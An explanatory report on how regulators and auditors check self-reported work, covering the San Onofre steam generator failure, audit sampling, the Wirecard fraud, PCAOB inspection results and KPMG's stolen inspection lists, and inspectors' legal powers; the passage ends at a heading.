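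Edison bought the new generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Each had 9,727 closely packed U-shaped tubes, more than the originals had. An NRC rule lets licensees change their plants without prior approval if the change passes eight tests. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), a memo by three senior NRC officials, explained that Edison sought approval only for some related changes to its licence, such as the criteria for inspecting tubes. NRC inspectors reviewed Edison's reasoning in 2009 and found nothing wrong. But the rule only determines whether a licensee needs permission, and Edison remained responsible for verifying that the design would work.

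On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak after 11 months of operation. It leaked about 75 gallons a day, when the licence allowed 150, and the estimated radiation dose to the public was negligible. Edison shut the reactor down within hours and then discovered that more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against each other. It pressure-tested 129 tubes, and eight failed.

The tubes were vibrating because of fluid-elastic instability. When steam flows past tubes faster than a critical speed, small vibrations grow instead of dying away. Designers divide the expected speed by the critical speed and keep the result, called the stability ratio, below 1. Mitsubishi's design values did not exceed 0.5, which seemed to leave a wide margin. Mitsubishi had used one code, FIT-III, to calculate the speed and density of the steam and water, and a second code to calculate vibration from those results.

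NRC investigators built their own model with ATHOS, a steam generator code from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group. The NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012) compares results for the one tube that three of the analyses had in common.

| Calculation | Peak speed at the tube |
|---|---|
| Mitsubishi, using FIT-III (the basis of the design) | 2.5 metres per second |
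| NRC, using ATHOS | 5.2 metres per second |
| Mitsubishi, using ATHOS | 5.6 metres per second |

Two other manufacturers, Westinghouse and AREVA, also found much higher speeds than FIT-III had, in places up to four times as high. The four recalculations were not fully independent, because Westinghouse used its own version of ATHOS and only AREVA's French code was a different program. The match with the damage is more convincing, because ATHOS calculated the fastest and driest steam in the same part of the generator where Edison had found the worn tubes.

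The calculations gave nearly the same conditions in both reactors, so they did not explain why Unit 3's tubes had worn far more in about half the time. The investigators thought the bars holding Unit 3's tubes in place probably damped the vibration less well.

The NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013) gives Mitsubishi's explanation for the low speeds. Steam speeds up when it squeezes between tubes, and an engineering standard gives a formula for this:

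speed in the gap = speed without tubes × P ÷ (P − D)

D is the tube diameter, 0.75 inches. P is the distance between the centres of neighbouring tubes, for which the standard required a value of 1.0 inch in this layout. The steam should therefore speed up by a factor of 1.0 ÷ (1.0 − 0.75), or 4. FIT-III instead used a distance of 1.73 inches, measured in a different direction, which gives a factor of 1.73 ÷ (1.73 − 0.75), or about 1.8. This difference alone makes the speeds too low by a factor of about 2.3. The NRC estimated that they were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in total. When analysts used the ATHOS results and assumed that one of a tube's supports was not working, as Mitsubishi's own criteria required, some stability ratios rose above 1.

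The mistake went unnoticed partly because two groups at Mitsubishi shared the work. Mitsubishi's research centre ran FIT-III and passed the speeds to the steam generator designers, who entered them into the vibration code without realizing the speeds were wrong. Both spacings appeared in a report that Edison approved in 2008.

Edison's staff questioned the FIT-III results at design meetings but eventually accepted them. Mitsubishi responded to concerns about the speeds by comparing them with those in its other steam generators, but it had also calculated those with FIT-III, so the comparison contained the same mistake as the design. Mitsubishi could have done a better check with ATHOS, because San Onofre already had an ATHOS model of its old generators and Edison's contract gave Mitsubishi the option of updating it.

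Mitsubishi gave the investigators a 2002 report in which both FIT-III and ATHOS matched data from a French experiment. The investigators had too little detail to judge that comparison, and they were not convinced that Mitsubishi had tested FIT-III adequately.

It is hard to say whether the NRC would have caught the mistake if Edison had needed full approval. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined this question in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that a former NRC official told the inspector general that a full review might have found the flaw. Dapas and colleagues defended the rule and called the problems with Edison's paperwork "tangential to the technical cause".

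Reviewers who ran ATHOS would have seen speeds about twice as high as Mitsubishi's, and would surely have asked why. But the NRC's guidance at the time was vague about how closely to examine vibration in steam generator tubes, so they might never have run it. They would probably also have shared the industry's standard assumption that if the tubes were kept from vibrating out of the plane of their U-shaped bend, they would not vibrate within that plane either. San Onofre was the first known case in which they did.

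The NRC found that Edison had failed to verify the design, and rated the violation at Unit 3 as having low to moderate safety significance. Edison permanently closed both reactors in June 2013. NRC staff then began work on guidance that would call for a more detailed review, possibly including the calculations themselves, when a steam generator falls well outside the range of designs that have worked before.

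### Using other departments' reactor data

In April, the NRC (2026) proposed a rule that would let companies make more use of data from reactors the agency did not license. The rule covers designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense) has authorized and tested in demonstration reactors. Jeremy Bowen, the head of the NRC's advanced reactor office, said that the agency would "build on that work, not repeat it". The rule is part of the NRC's response to Executive Order 14300, which directed it to reform.

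To get approval under the proposal, a company would still have to explain any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one. How far the NRC relied on the other department's review would depend on how well the company showed that it met the NRC's own requirements.

Measurements from a working reactor could help the NRC test safety codes. A demonstration reactor that relied on natural circulation, for example, could supply some of the stability data missing for designs like Clinch River's. The NRC would still need the codes to predict what would happen if a large pipe broke, because a year of good operation would not show that.

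Relying on another department's safety calculations is riskier than using its measurements. If NRC staff accepted those calculations without running their own, they would lose a chance to catch an error. Even a confirmatory run might not be fully independent, because the NRC has linked TRACE to BISON, the Department of Energy's fuel code. If the department had used BISON to assess the demonstration reactor, a mistake in that code could appear in both analyses.

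## How do auditors test accounts that management prepared?

Auditors can often check a company's figures with outsiders, because its banks, customers and suppliers keep their own records. If a company claims to have $10 million in the bank, for example, the auditor can ask the bank to confirm the balance. NRC staff, by contrast, take a plant's dimensions from the licensee.

### What an audit opinion covers

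An auditor who gives a clean opinion claims reasonable assurance, not certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The opinion covers the accounts as a whole, so individual figures may still be slightly wrong. It isn't a judgement on whether the company is well run or its shares are worth buying. A company can fail soon after a clean opinion, although PCAOB standards require the auditor to add a paragraph to the report if there is substantial doubt about the company's survival.

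Finding fraud is part of an auditor's job, but only if the fraud is large enough to affect the audit opinion. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement by the SEC's chief accountant, calls this responsibility a critical aspect of the auditor's role. An employee's theft of $5,000 from a large company would not affect the opinion, but managers inventing a third of the company's profits would.

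### The steps of an audit

An imaginary furniture maker has a pre-tax profit of $70 million, and its customers owe it $50 million for furniture they have already received. Its auditor starts by working out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. If managers earn bonuses for sales growth, they may record sales early or make them up. Under US standards, auditors should presume a risk of fraud in revenue and gather more evidence where the risk is higher.

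The auditor also decides how large a misstatement must be to matter, a threshold called materiality. Many auditors start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, or $3.5 million here. Because smaller misstatements in several accounts can add up, the auditor sets a lower limit for each account, called the tolerable misstatement. For the $50 million that customers owe, that limit might be $2.5 million. A smaller misstatement can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

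The auditor next tests the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for preventing and catching errors. The furniture maker might let staff issue an invoice only after the warehouse has recorded a delivery. The auditor picks some invoices and checks whether staff followed the rule. If they did, the auditor can do less testing of the $50 million itself, but still has to do some, because senior managers can often override the controls.

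To test the balance, the auditor takes a sample of unpaid invoices and compares each one with the order, the delivery record and any later payment. The auditor also asks customers to confirm what they owe. PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, requires the auditor to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies directly. If a customer sends its reply to the company, the auditor must ask the customer to resend it to the auditor. The auditor should also consider whether the person replying has a reason to mislead.

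The wording of the request also affects the strength of the evidence. A blank form, on which the customer fills in the amount, can give better evidence than one that states the amount and asks the customer to agree, but fewer customers may return it. Requests that ask for a reply only if the customer disagrees provide much weaker evidence, since a customer who doesn't reply may simply not have opened the letter. When someone else holds cash for the company, the auditor must get a confirmation or look directly at the holder's records, for instance on the bank's secure website.

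Near the end of the audit, managers sign a letter stating that they have given the auditor all the relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know about. The letter proves little, because a dishonest manager will sign it too. But it makes it harder for managers to claim later that the auditor never asked, and under US standards an auditor cannot give a clean opinion if managers refuse to sign.

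Finally, the auditor adds up the misstatements that management has not corrected and decides whether they are material. The auditor can give a clean opinion, a qualified one that makes an exception for a particular problem, an adverse one if the accounts are seriously misleading, or no opinion if there is too little evidence.

### Why 60 items can be enough

The furniture maker may have thousands of unpaid invoices, but the auditor can test the $50 million with a fairly small sample:

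sample size = confidence factor × balance ÷ tolerable misstatement = 3.0 × 50 ÷ 2.5 = 60

The factor of 3.0 assumes 95% confidence and that the auditor expects to find no errors. The auditor weights the sample by dollars. To do this, the auditor lists the invoices with a running total, picks a random starting point in the first $833,333 ($50 million ÷ 60), and selects every 833,333rd dollar from there. The auditor then tests the whole invoice containing each selected dollar. A $400,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be sampled as a $40,000 one, and any invoice for $833,333 or more is certain to be sampled.

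If $2.5 million of the balance is false, 5% of the dollars are false, and the chance that 60 randomly chosen dollars all miss them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. (The factor of 3.0 comes from a slightly simpler formula, which gives 5%.) So if all 60 invoices are sound, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the balance is not overstated by more than $2.5 million. The auditor needs about the same sample for a company with 500,000 invoices as for one with 5,000, as long as the dollar amounts are the same.

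If the auditor finds one completely false invoice, the factor rises to about 4.74, and the most that the balance could plausibly be overstated by becomes 4.74 × $833,333, or nearly $4 million. That is above the tolerable misstatement, so the auditor would have to test more invoices or ask the company to investigate and correct the balance.

All of this assumes the auditor can recognize a false invoice. Suppose a manager invented 5% of the balance and forged an order and a delivery record for each fake sale. If the auditor spots only one forgery in ten, each selected dollar has a 0.5% chance of exposing the fraud, and the chance of catching it in a sample of 60 is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26%. If the forgeries are perfect, the chance is zero at any sample size.

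Outside confirmation can catch forged paperwork, but a customer who has agreed to help the manager will confirm a debt that doesn't exist. Auditors also draw the sample from the company's own list, so it won't help them find debts that the company left off.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, was worth $28 billion at its peak and belonged to the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. Much of its reported profit came from "third-party acquiring", in which partner companies abroad processed payments for customers Wirecard referred to them, and Wirecard recorded the customers' fees as its own revenue. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that three partners had supplied half of Wirecard's revenue and almost all of its profit in recent years.

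The partners supposedly paid most of what they owed Wirecard into bank accounts that a trustee managed, and Wirecard counted the money as cash. It was meant to stay in the accounts as security, in case the partners lost money on customers Wirecard had sent them.

After the newspaper's reports, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the audit firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes how Wirecard's accountants recorded this cash. Every three months the trustee sent a letter stating the total in the accounts, without listing any payments, and the accountants entered that total. Wirecard's auditor, EY, also received balance confirmations from the trustee. KPMG found that these matched Wirecard's books, but the match proved little because both sets of figures came from the trustee.

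KPMG traced €85 million of partner payments from 2016 to 2018 into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. It could not get bank statements for about another €1 billion that had supposedly gone to the trustee. The trustee resigned in late 2019 and stopped answering questions. An Asian law firm took over as trustee, and Wirecard told KPMG that the money was now at two other banks. KPMG saw no evidence that Wirecard had checked whether either trustee was reliable.

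In March 2020, an employee at a branch of one of the banks told KPMG's investigators that the money was there and belonged to Wirecard. EY gave the investigators scanned confirmations from both banks. KPMG wanted confirmations directly from the bank departments that normally handle such requests, but it had not received any when it finished its report in April, a delay attributed to the pandemic.

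Wirecard had told KPMG that nobody kept formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017, but in April 2020 EY produced minutes for those years. KPMG also never received the final letter of representations it had requested from Wirecard's management board. KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the partner revenue existed.

Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) presented this much more favorably. It described the revenue as "verified" by the standards of an ordinary audit and listed the trustees' balance confirmations among the documents KPMG had received. On June 18, Wirecard announced that EY could not get enough evidence for €1.9 billion in the trustee accounts and that some confirmations appeared to be false, according to BTW Media. Four days later, its board said the money probably did not exist. Wirecard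 filed for insolvency that month.

Two former Wirecard employees have since described how they deceived the auditors. The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that the company's former head of accounting admitted forging a document about a €50 million payment, supposedly from one of the trustee accounts. The document later went to KPMG and EY. He denied involvement in the wider fraud. Oliver Bellenhaus, who had run Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary, told a Munich court that staff once rented space in a Dubai hotel and generated fake transactions there for an audit, BusinessLIVE (2022) reported.

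Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, denies wrongdoing and says that others ran the scheme without his knowledge, according to DW. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the judges said his claim to be a victim was baseless. The court plans to give its verdict on him and two co-defendants on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

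### The regulator and the journalists

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, initially suspected Wirecard's critics. In 2019 it opened an investigation into the Financial Times for market manipulation, according to a timeline on UBC Wiki, and it filed a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. It also banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. Investors who bet against a company sometimes spread false stories about it, so BaFin had some reason for suspicion, but it should have looked just as hard at Wirecard.

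*Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, found several failures in how Germany supervised Wirecard's accounts. A separate panel normally examined company accounts first, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, could step in if needed. The panel did not examine Wirecard's reports for 2015 to 2017 despite allegations in the press, and BaFin did not ask it to. When the two bodies looked into Wirecard's accounts in 2019, they did not examine its partner business until October, although the press had been questioning it since early that year.

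BaFin's accounting team missed relevant articles about Wirecard, even some that preceded sharp falls in its share price. Members of BaFin's market abuse team, who were supposed to pass on useful information, had traded Wirecard shares. ESMA judged that both bodies had enough skilled people, so a lack of staff doesn't explain the failure.

### The confirmation that would have exposed the fraud

EY's audit of Wirecard failed at third-party confirmation. EY had letters about bank balances from a trustee working for Wirecard, but these were second-hand evidence. An independent check would have been to write to the bank's head office, at an address EY had found itself, and ask which accounts existed and who owned the money. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that EY had gone more than three years without asking a Singapore bank for this information. EY said it had faced an elaborate fraud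 involving people around the world, and that even a robust audit may not uncover collusion.

EY's defence is partly right, since the branch employee who reassured KPMG shows that even a visit to a bank can mislead. But EY could have asked the bank's head office, whose reply would have been much harder to fake. It could also have asked the trustee to transfer several hundred million euros, a large part of the money, to an account at a bank that EY trusted. Forged bank statements would not have been enough to pass that test.

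The Financial Times had tried something similar with customers. It looked for 34 companies that internal documents listed as customers of one of the partners. Eight had shut down before the sales in question, and 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of other customers, but it never gave KPMG the real names for 2016 to 2018.

### Using AI to check every transaction

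KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records, meant to cover all payments through the three partners in December 2019. The totals matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%, and KPMG had so far found no significant reason to doubt that the data was authentic. But if the statements were invented, the records could have been invented to match them. KPMG still planned to trace the payments into the trustee accounts and contact a sample of merchants, which would have checked the records against outside evidence.

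Audit firms now use software, including AI, to examine whole sets of transactions instead of samples. A program can compare every sale with its order, delivery and payment. Machine learning can also flag unusual accounting entries, even without examples of fraud to learn from. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), the first AI guidance from the UK's audit regulator, includes an example of this. According to GRC Report's *AI in Audit Gets a Reality Check with FRC’s New Guidance*, audit firms must be able to explain what such a tool does and how its results inform the audit, even if they bought it.

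Testing every entry removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but it can create many false alarms. Suppose a company has a million entries, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a tool flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 1% of the honest ones. The tool will flag 90 fraudulent entries and about 10,000 honest ones. Someone has to investigate all of these, though fewer than one in a hundred is fraudulent.

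Firms have also begun to use generative and agentic AI. CFO Dive reported that EY introduced both in 2026 for work such as searching audit files and checking that documentation is consistent. EY plans to have AI agents help prepare audit work, with people reviewing the output and reaching the conclusions. EY partly credits technology for its better PCAOB inspection results in 2025, but those results predate these tools.

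In March 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls the first from any audit regulator. Auditors could use such AI to summarize board minutes or review contracts, according to GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human*. The risks include faulty output, such as a summary that omits the one important paragraph in the minutes, and auditors misusing sound output. The FRC also warned that people remain accountable for audit quality, Hinks (2026) reports in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI*.

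In the US, new PCAOB requirements address a problem closer to Wirecard's. For financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, when a company gives its auditors electronic records that it received from outside sources, such as bank data, the auditors must evaluate whether the records are reliable. They can test whether the company changed the records, or test the controls meant to stop it from doing so.

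## Do PCAOB inspections show that audits are getting better?

In 2025, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they reviewed at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), down from 20% a year earlier. These are the four largest US audit firms, and their clients make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Better auditing probably explains some of the fall, but the inspection results can't show how much because of the way inspectors choose and review audits. A former PCAOB lawyer also suspects that somebody softened the findings.

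### What inspectors look at

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes how inspectors choose audits. At the firms they visit every year, they pick about three-quarters of the audits by risk, based on factors such as the client's industry and size and the firm's past results. In 2024 their priorities included regional banks, companies that had merged and companies with large holdings of digital assets. They choose another 16% to 21% at random. A small team selects the rest to study new issues, such as how auditors deal with a client's use of AI.

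Inspectors then review only parts of each audit. They usually choose areas that are complex or important to the accounts, most often revenue. They also look at some routine areas, such as debt or expenses, and vary these from year to year.

If inspectors think the work in one of these areas fell short, they discuss it with the auditors. If they aren't satisfied, they send the firm a written comment form, and the firm can respond. The PCAOB then decides whether the problem goes into the inspection report, and where:

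- Part I.A covers audits with too little evidence for the opinion.
- Part I.B covers other breaches of PCAOB rules, such as failing to tell the client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) something it should know.
- Part I.C covers possible breaches of the rules on independence, for example if an auditor owns shares in a client.
- Part II covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control. It stays private unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months.

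In 2024, inspectors found at least one deficiency in 76% of the audits they had picked at random, but expected to put only 19% of these audits in Part I.A. A firm's "deficiency rate" usually means its Part I.A rate.

### Why the rate isn't the share of bad audits

Choosing audits by risk tends to raise the Part I.A rate. In 2024 the rate was about 37% for audits chosen by risk, nearly twice the rate for audits chosen at random. But in 2023 the two rates were almost the same (40% and 39%), so a fixed adjustment can't correct for this.

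Reviewing only parts of an audit lowers the published deficiency rate. If an audit has one serious flaw, in one of ten areas, and inspectors review three areas at random, they have a 30% chance of reviewing the flawed one. If they don't, the audit counts as clean. The PCAOB also warns in *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* that the audits are not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable between firms or over time. The true share of deficient audits could therefore be higher or lower than the published rate.

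A company's accounts may be correct even if the audit was deficient. If the furniture maker's auditor had tested 20 invoices instead of 60, the chance of missing a $2.5 million overstatement would have risen from about 5% to 36% (0.95²⁰). That could be a Part I.A deficiency even if every invoice was genuine. Larger companies also need an audit opinion on their internal controls, and deficient work on that opinion alone can put an audit in Part I.A.

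After a Part I.A finding, auditors often go back and do the missing work. Sometimes they discover a material misstatement and the company has to correct its accounts, but this seems to be rare. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) states that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a correction. The center represents audit firms, so it has an interest in making the findings look harmless. The figure is still reassuring about the accounts, but less so about the audits, because if most companies keep honest books, an auditor who skips tests will usually miss nothing material.

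### The rate since 2020

The figures through 2024 are from *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (Ho, 2025). The 2025 figures are from a PCAOB staff report, as described in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

| Inspection year | Part I.A rate, all firms | Part I.A rate, Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
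| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% (later revised to 38%) | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

Inspectors mostly review audits of the previous year's accounts, so the 2025 figures largely cover audits of 2024 accounts. The all-firm figures also depend on which firms are inspected each year. Inspectors visit most small firms only once every three years, and some firms drop out altogether. BF Borgers, which had more than 100 public clients, dropped out after the SEC effectively shut it down in 2024 over fraudulent audits.

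The Big Four figures are easier to compare, since inspectors visit the same four firms every year and review about 64 audits at each. They put 50 of 255 audits in Part I.A in 2024 and 20 of 256 in 2025, according to the counts in Ho and in Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. A standard test shows whether luck could explain the difference:

- The rates are 19.6% and 7.8%, a difference of 11.8 percentage points.
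- If nothing had really changed, the best estimate of the rate in both years would be 70 ÷ 511, or 13.7%.
- The standard error of the difference would then be √(0.137 × 0.863 × (1/255 + 1/256)), or about 3.0 points.
- The difference is 3.9 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries. The real probability is higher because audits by one firm share methods and training, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is still a poor explanation. The calculation can't show whether the audits or the inspections changed.

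EY accounts for half of the fall, since its Part I.A audits dropped from 18 to 3. The combined rate at the other three firms declined fairly steadily, from about 22% in 2023 to 17% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. EY's rate went from 37% to 28% to 5% over the same years, so its result most needs explaining.

### Better audits or softer findings?

EY calls its 2025 result its best ever and credits a $1 billion investment in technology and people. Some of this is plausible. When the Big Four's rate fell in 2024, PCAOB staff pointed to changes they had seen at the larger firms, including more in-person work, more training for junior staff and closer supervision. But the firms may simply have recovered from the pandemic years, when their results got much worse. An 8% rate isn't far below the 12% of 2020, and Deloitte had a 4% rate that year, as Ho and Flook (2026) note in *Big Four firms show significant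 improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

Results from abroad fit this explanation less well. The deficiency rate for foreign firms in the big international networks rose from 24% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators around the world also recorded slightly more findings in 2025. But the US firms may have invested more in new technology, or invested earlier, and other regulators inspect in different ways.

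Inspectors' published plans suggest that they chose harder audits in 2025 rather than easier ones. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Outline 2025 Inspection Priorities* reports that staff planned to focus on industries with more deficiencies, which should have raised the deficiency rate.

The third possibility is that inspectors found as many problems as before but fewer reached the final reports. George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, makes this case in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report, which the PCAOB's board can then change. After the board approves the final version, the firm can ask the SEC to review the findings. Both steps are confidential. The SEC had replaced most of the board by the time these reports came out, and the law firm Parker Poe had predicted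 "less harsh inspection results" under the new members.

Kramer's main clue is the dates on the reports. All four had the same date the previous year, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. He thinks the most likely reason is that PwC and EY challenged some findings and the board spent time considering the challenges. He considers an SEC review less likely because the PCAOB would normally have published a partly redacted report while the SEC decided. He also points out that the PCAOB's chairman, the chairman's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and asks whether they stayed out of any decision about EY's report.

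Kramer admits that he is speculating, and the dates are weak evidence because Deloitte's rate was as low as EY's, yet its report was among the first. The timing of the fall is also some evidence against him. The PCAOB's acting chair said in 2025 that preliminary results for the large firms were improving, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the new chairman didn't take office until February 2026. The rate for annually inspected US firms outside the big networks fell even further, from 52% to 18%. Favors for the most powerful firms wouldn't explain that, although a general loosening of standards would.

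Better auditing and recovery from the pandemic together seem the most likely explanation for most of the fall, though EY's result is still in doubt. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said that staff were still working to identify the causes.

Better evidence exists, or could exist:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Better audits | A second team of inspectors, who don't know the year or the first result, reviews files from both years and finds fewer problems in the later ones |
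| Changed selection | The rate falls much less among audits of similar companies, or among those picked at random |
| Softened findings | Inspectors wrote about as many comment forms as in 2024, but more of their findings vanished between the draft and final reports |

The law keeps the comment forms and draft reports confidential. Kramer notes that a firm may show them to its clients' audit committees, and he thinks Congress could probably obtain them too. Comparing the drafts with the final reports would be the quickest way to settle whether he is right.

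### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

A firm can also improve its results by finding out which audits inspectors will choose. KPMG's US firm did this after a run of poor inspections, as the SEC described in its 2019 order against the firm. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official, who brought confidential documents and told his new colleagues which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Another PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, soon joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked the selections for the next two rounds of inspections.

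KPMG staff used the 2016 list to revisit several bank audits. They had already signed the opinions, but auditors then had 45 days to finish assembling their files, and KPMG used that time to improve the paperwork before inspectors saw it. The scheme ended in early 2017 after a KPMG partner learned that her own client was on the new list and reported it. KPMG told the regulators and in 2019 paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

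Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, 300 of them deficient, and inspectors choose 50 at random. They should find about 15 deficient ones. If the firm sees the list first and repairs those 15, the deficiency rate among inspected audits drops from 30% to zero, while about 285 of the firm's 1,000 audits are still deficient.

Firms can do a milder, legal version of this. The PCAOB publishes its priorities before each round of inspections, so firms know where to take extra care. This improves audits in those areas, which is partly why the PCAOB publishes the priorities, but it makes the deficiency rate a worse guide to the quality of other audit work. *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, an article on the accounting news site Going Concern, says firms have "figured out how to audit to the PCAOB’s satisfaction".

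The routine areas that inspectors vary each year are a useful check on this, because firms can't easily prepare for them. Inspectors found deficiencies in 14% of these areas in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. So at least some of the improvement up to 2024 was in parts of the audit that firms had less reason to prepare for inspection. The PCAOB has also cut the time for assembling audit files from 45 days to 14, partly to leave less opportunity for improper changes. The largest firms had to comply first, and the rest must comply for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025.

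### Do inspections improve audits?

Even if audits have improved, the inspections may not be the reason. To test this, researchers need to compare audits that inspectors could review with similar audits that they could not.

Some foreign governments have kept PCAOB inspectors out, so researchers can compare auditors who are open to inspection with auditors who aren't. Lamoreaux (2016) did this for auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* Auditors in countries that let inspectors in were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of managers manipulating profits. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, so inspection access may not explain all of the difference.

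*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses after PCAOB oversight reached a company, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more. Oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, so an event that affected the whole market at once wouldn't produce the same pattern. But the study measures investors' trust in the numbers, which could have been misplaced.

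*The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia, 2018) used confidential PCAOB data and found that firms tended to put more effort into audits after a serious finding, but in some cases reduced it after a clean inspection. If firms aim only to satisfy inspectors, more lenient inspections would eventually make audits worse.

Together, the three studies are fairly good evidence that audits are better with inspectors than without them. None of them shows whether audits improved in 2025, and they rely on indirect signs of quality, such as warnings about failing clients.

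### From single audits to whole firms

The PCAOB now wants to spend less of its effort on finding flaws in individual audits and more on each firm's quality control, the system for training and supervising auditors, checking their work and fixing problems. Logothetis says inspectors should ask whether that system "consistently produces high-quality audits". This makes sense because 64 audits are a small part of a Big Four firm's work, and a weakness in training could affect all of it.

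Inspectors already examine quality control, and firms have been slow to fix the problems inspectors find. In 2024 the PCAOB decided whether firms had dealt with the problems criticized in 101 earlier reports. In about a third of cases, the firm had left at least one unresolved. The most common unresolved problems included those with auditor independence and with the review that a second senior auditor does before the firm signs an opinion.

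A new standard, QC 1000, sets out what a firm's quality control system must do. The version the PCAOB adopted in May 2024 required firms to identify and respond to risks to the quality of their audits, evaluate the whole system every year, and report the result to the PCAOB. The new board later reopened the standard, saying that some of the costs might be unnecessary and that parts of it could be closer to the quality rules firms already follow elsewhere. In September 2026 the board voted to ease the requirements (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*), and the SEC approved the amended version in November. The standard is due to take effect on December 15, 2026 (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*).

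Logothetis also wants inspectors to use the firms' internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts to examine more closely, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could let the PCAOB inspect more audits. A firm knows its clients far better than inspectors do, so its assessments should be useful, but inspectors would then depend on the firm to identify its own weak audits.

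The senior people at KPMG who used the stolen lists worked in the group responsible for the firm's quality control. On paper, that group was reviewing audits and correcting their flaws, as a good system should, so inspectors who examined only the system might have judged it favorably. To find out whether it worked, they would have had to inspect audits that KPMG didn't know they would choose.

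## What can inspectors demand to see?

The law gives inspectors different access in each industry. NRC inspectors can walk around a reactor every day without warning, and the agency can demand answers under oath. FDA inspectors can read the patient records behind a drug trial, but they usually notify the trial site in advance and generally can't force anyone to testify. PCAOB inspectors see an auditor's papers but not the client's own books.

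| | FDA (drug research) | NRC (reactors) | PCAOB (audit firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 704 | Atomic Energy Act, section 161 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, sections 104 and 105 |
| Notice | Usually some | None needed for resident inspectors | Firms know in advance |
| Places and records | Trial sites, sponsors, laboratories and their trial records | The whole plant, its records and its activities | Audit working papers and quality control records |
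| Interviews and testimony | Can ask questions, but has no general power to compel testimony | Can interview staff, subpoena witnesses and demand sworn statements | Can require testimony from a firm's staff, but needs an SEC subpoena for outsiders |
| Frequency | Selected sites, mostly while the FDA reviews an application | Daily | Every year for the largest firms, at least every three years for others |
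| After a refusal | Prosecution, a court warrant or refusal to approve the drug | A fine, or an order changing, suspending or revoking the licence | A fine, suspension or loss of registration |
| Published | Outcome grades, warning letters and some inspectors' notes | Most inspection reports, without security details | Audit findings without clients' names, and quality control criticisms only if the firm doesn't fix them within 12 months |

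### Trial sites, sponsors and laboratories

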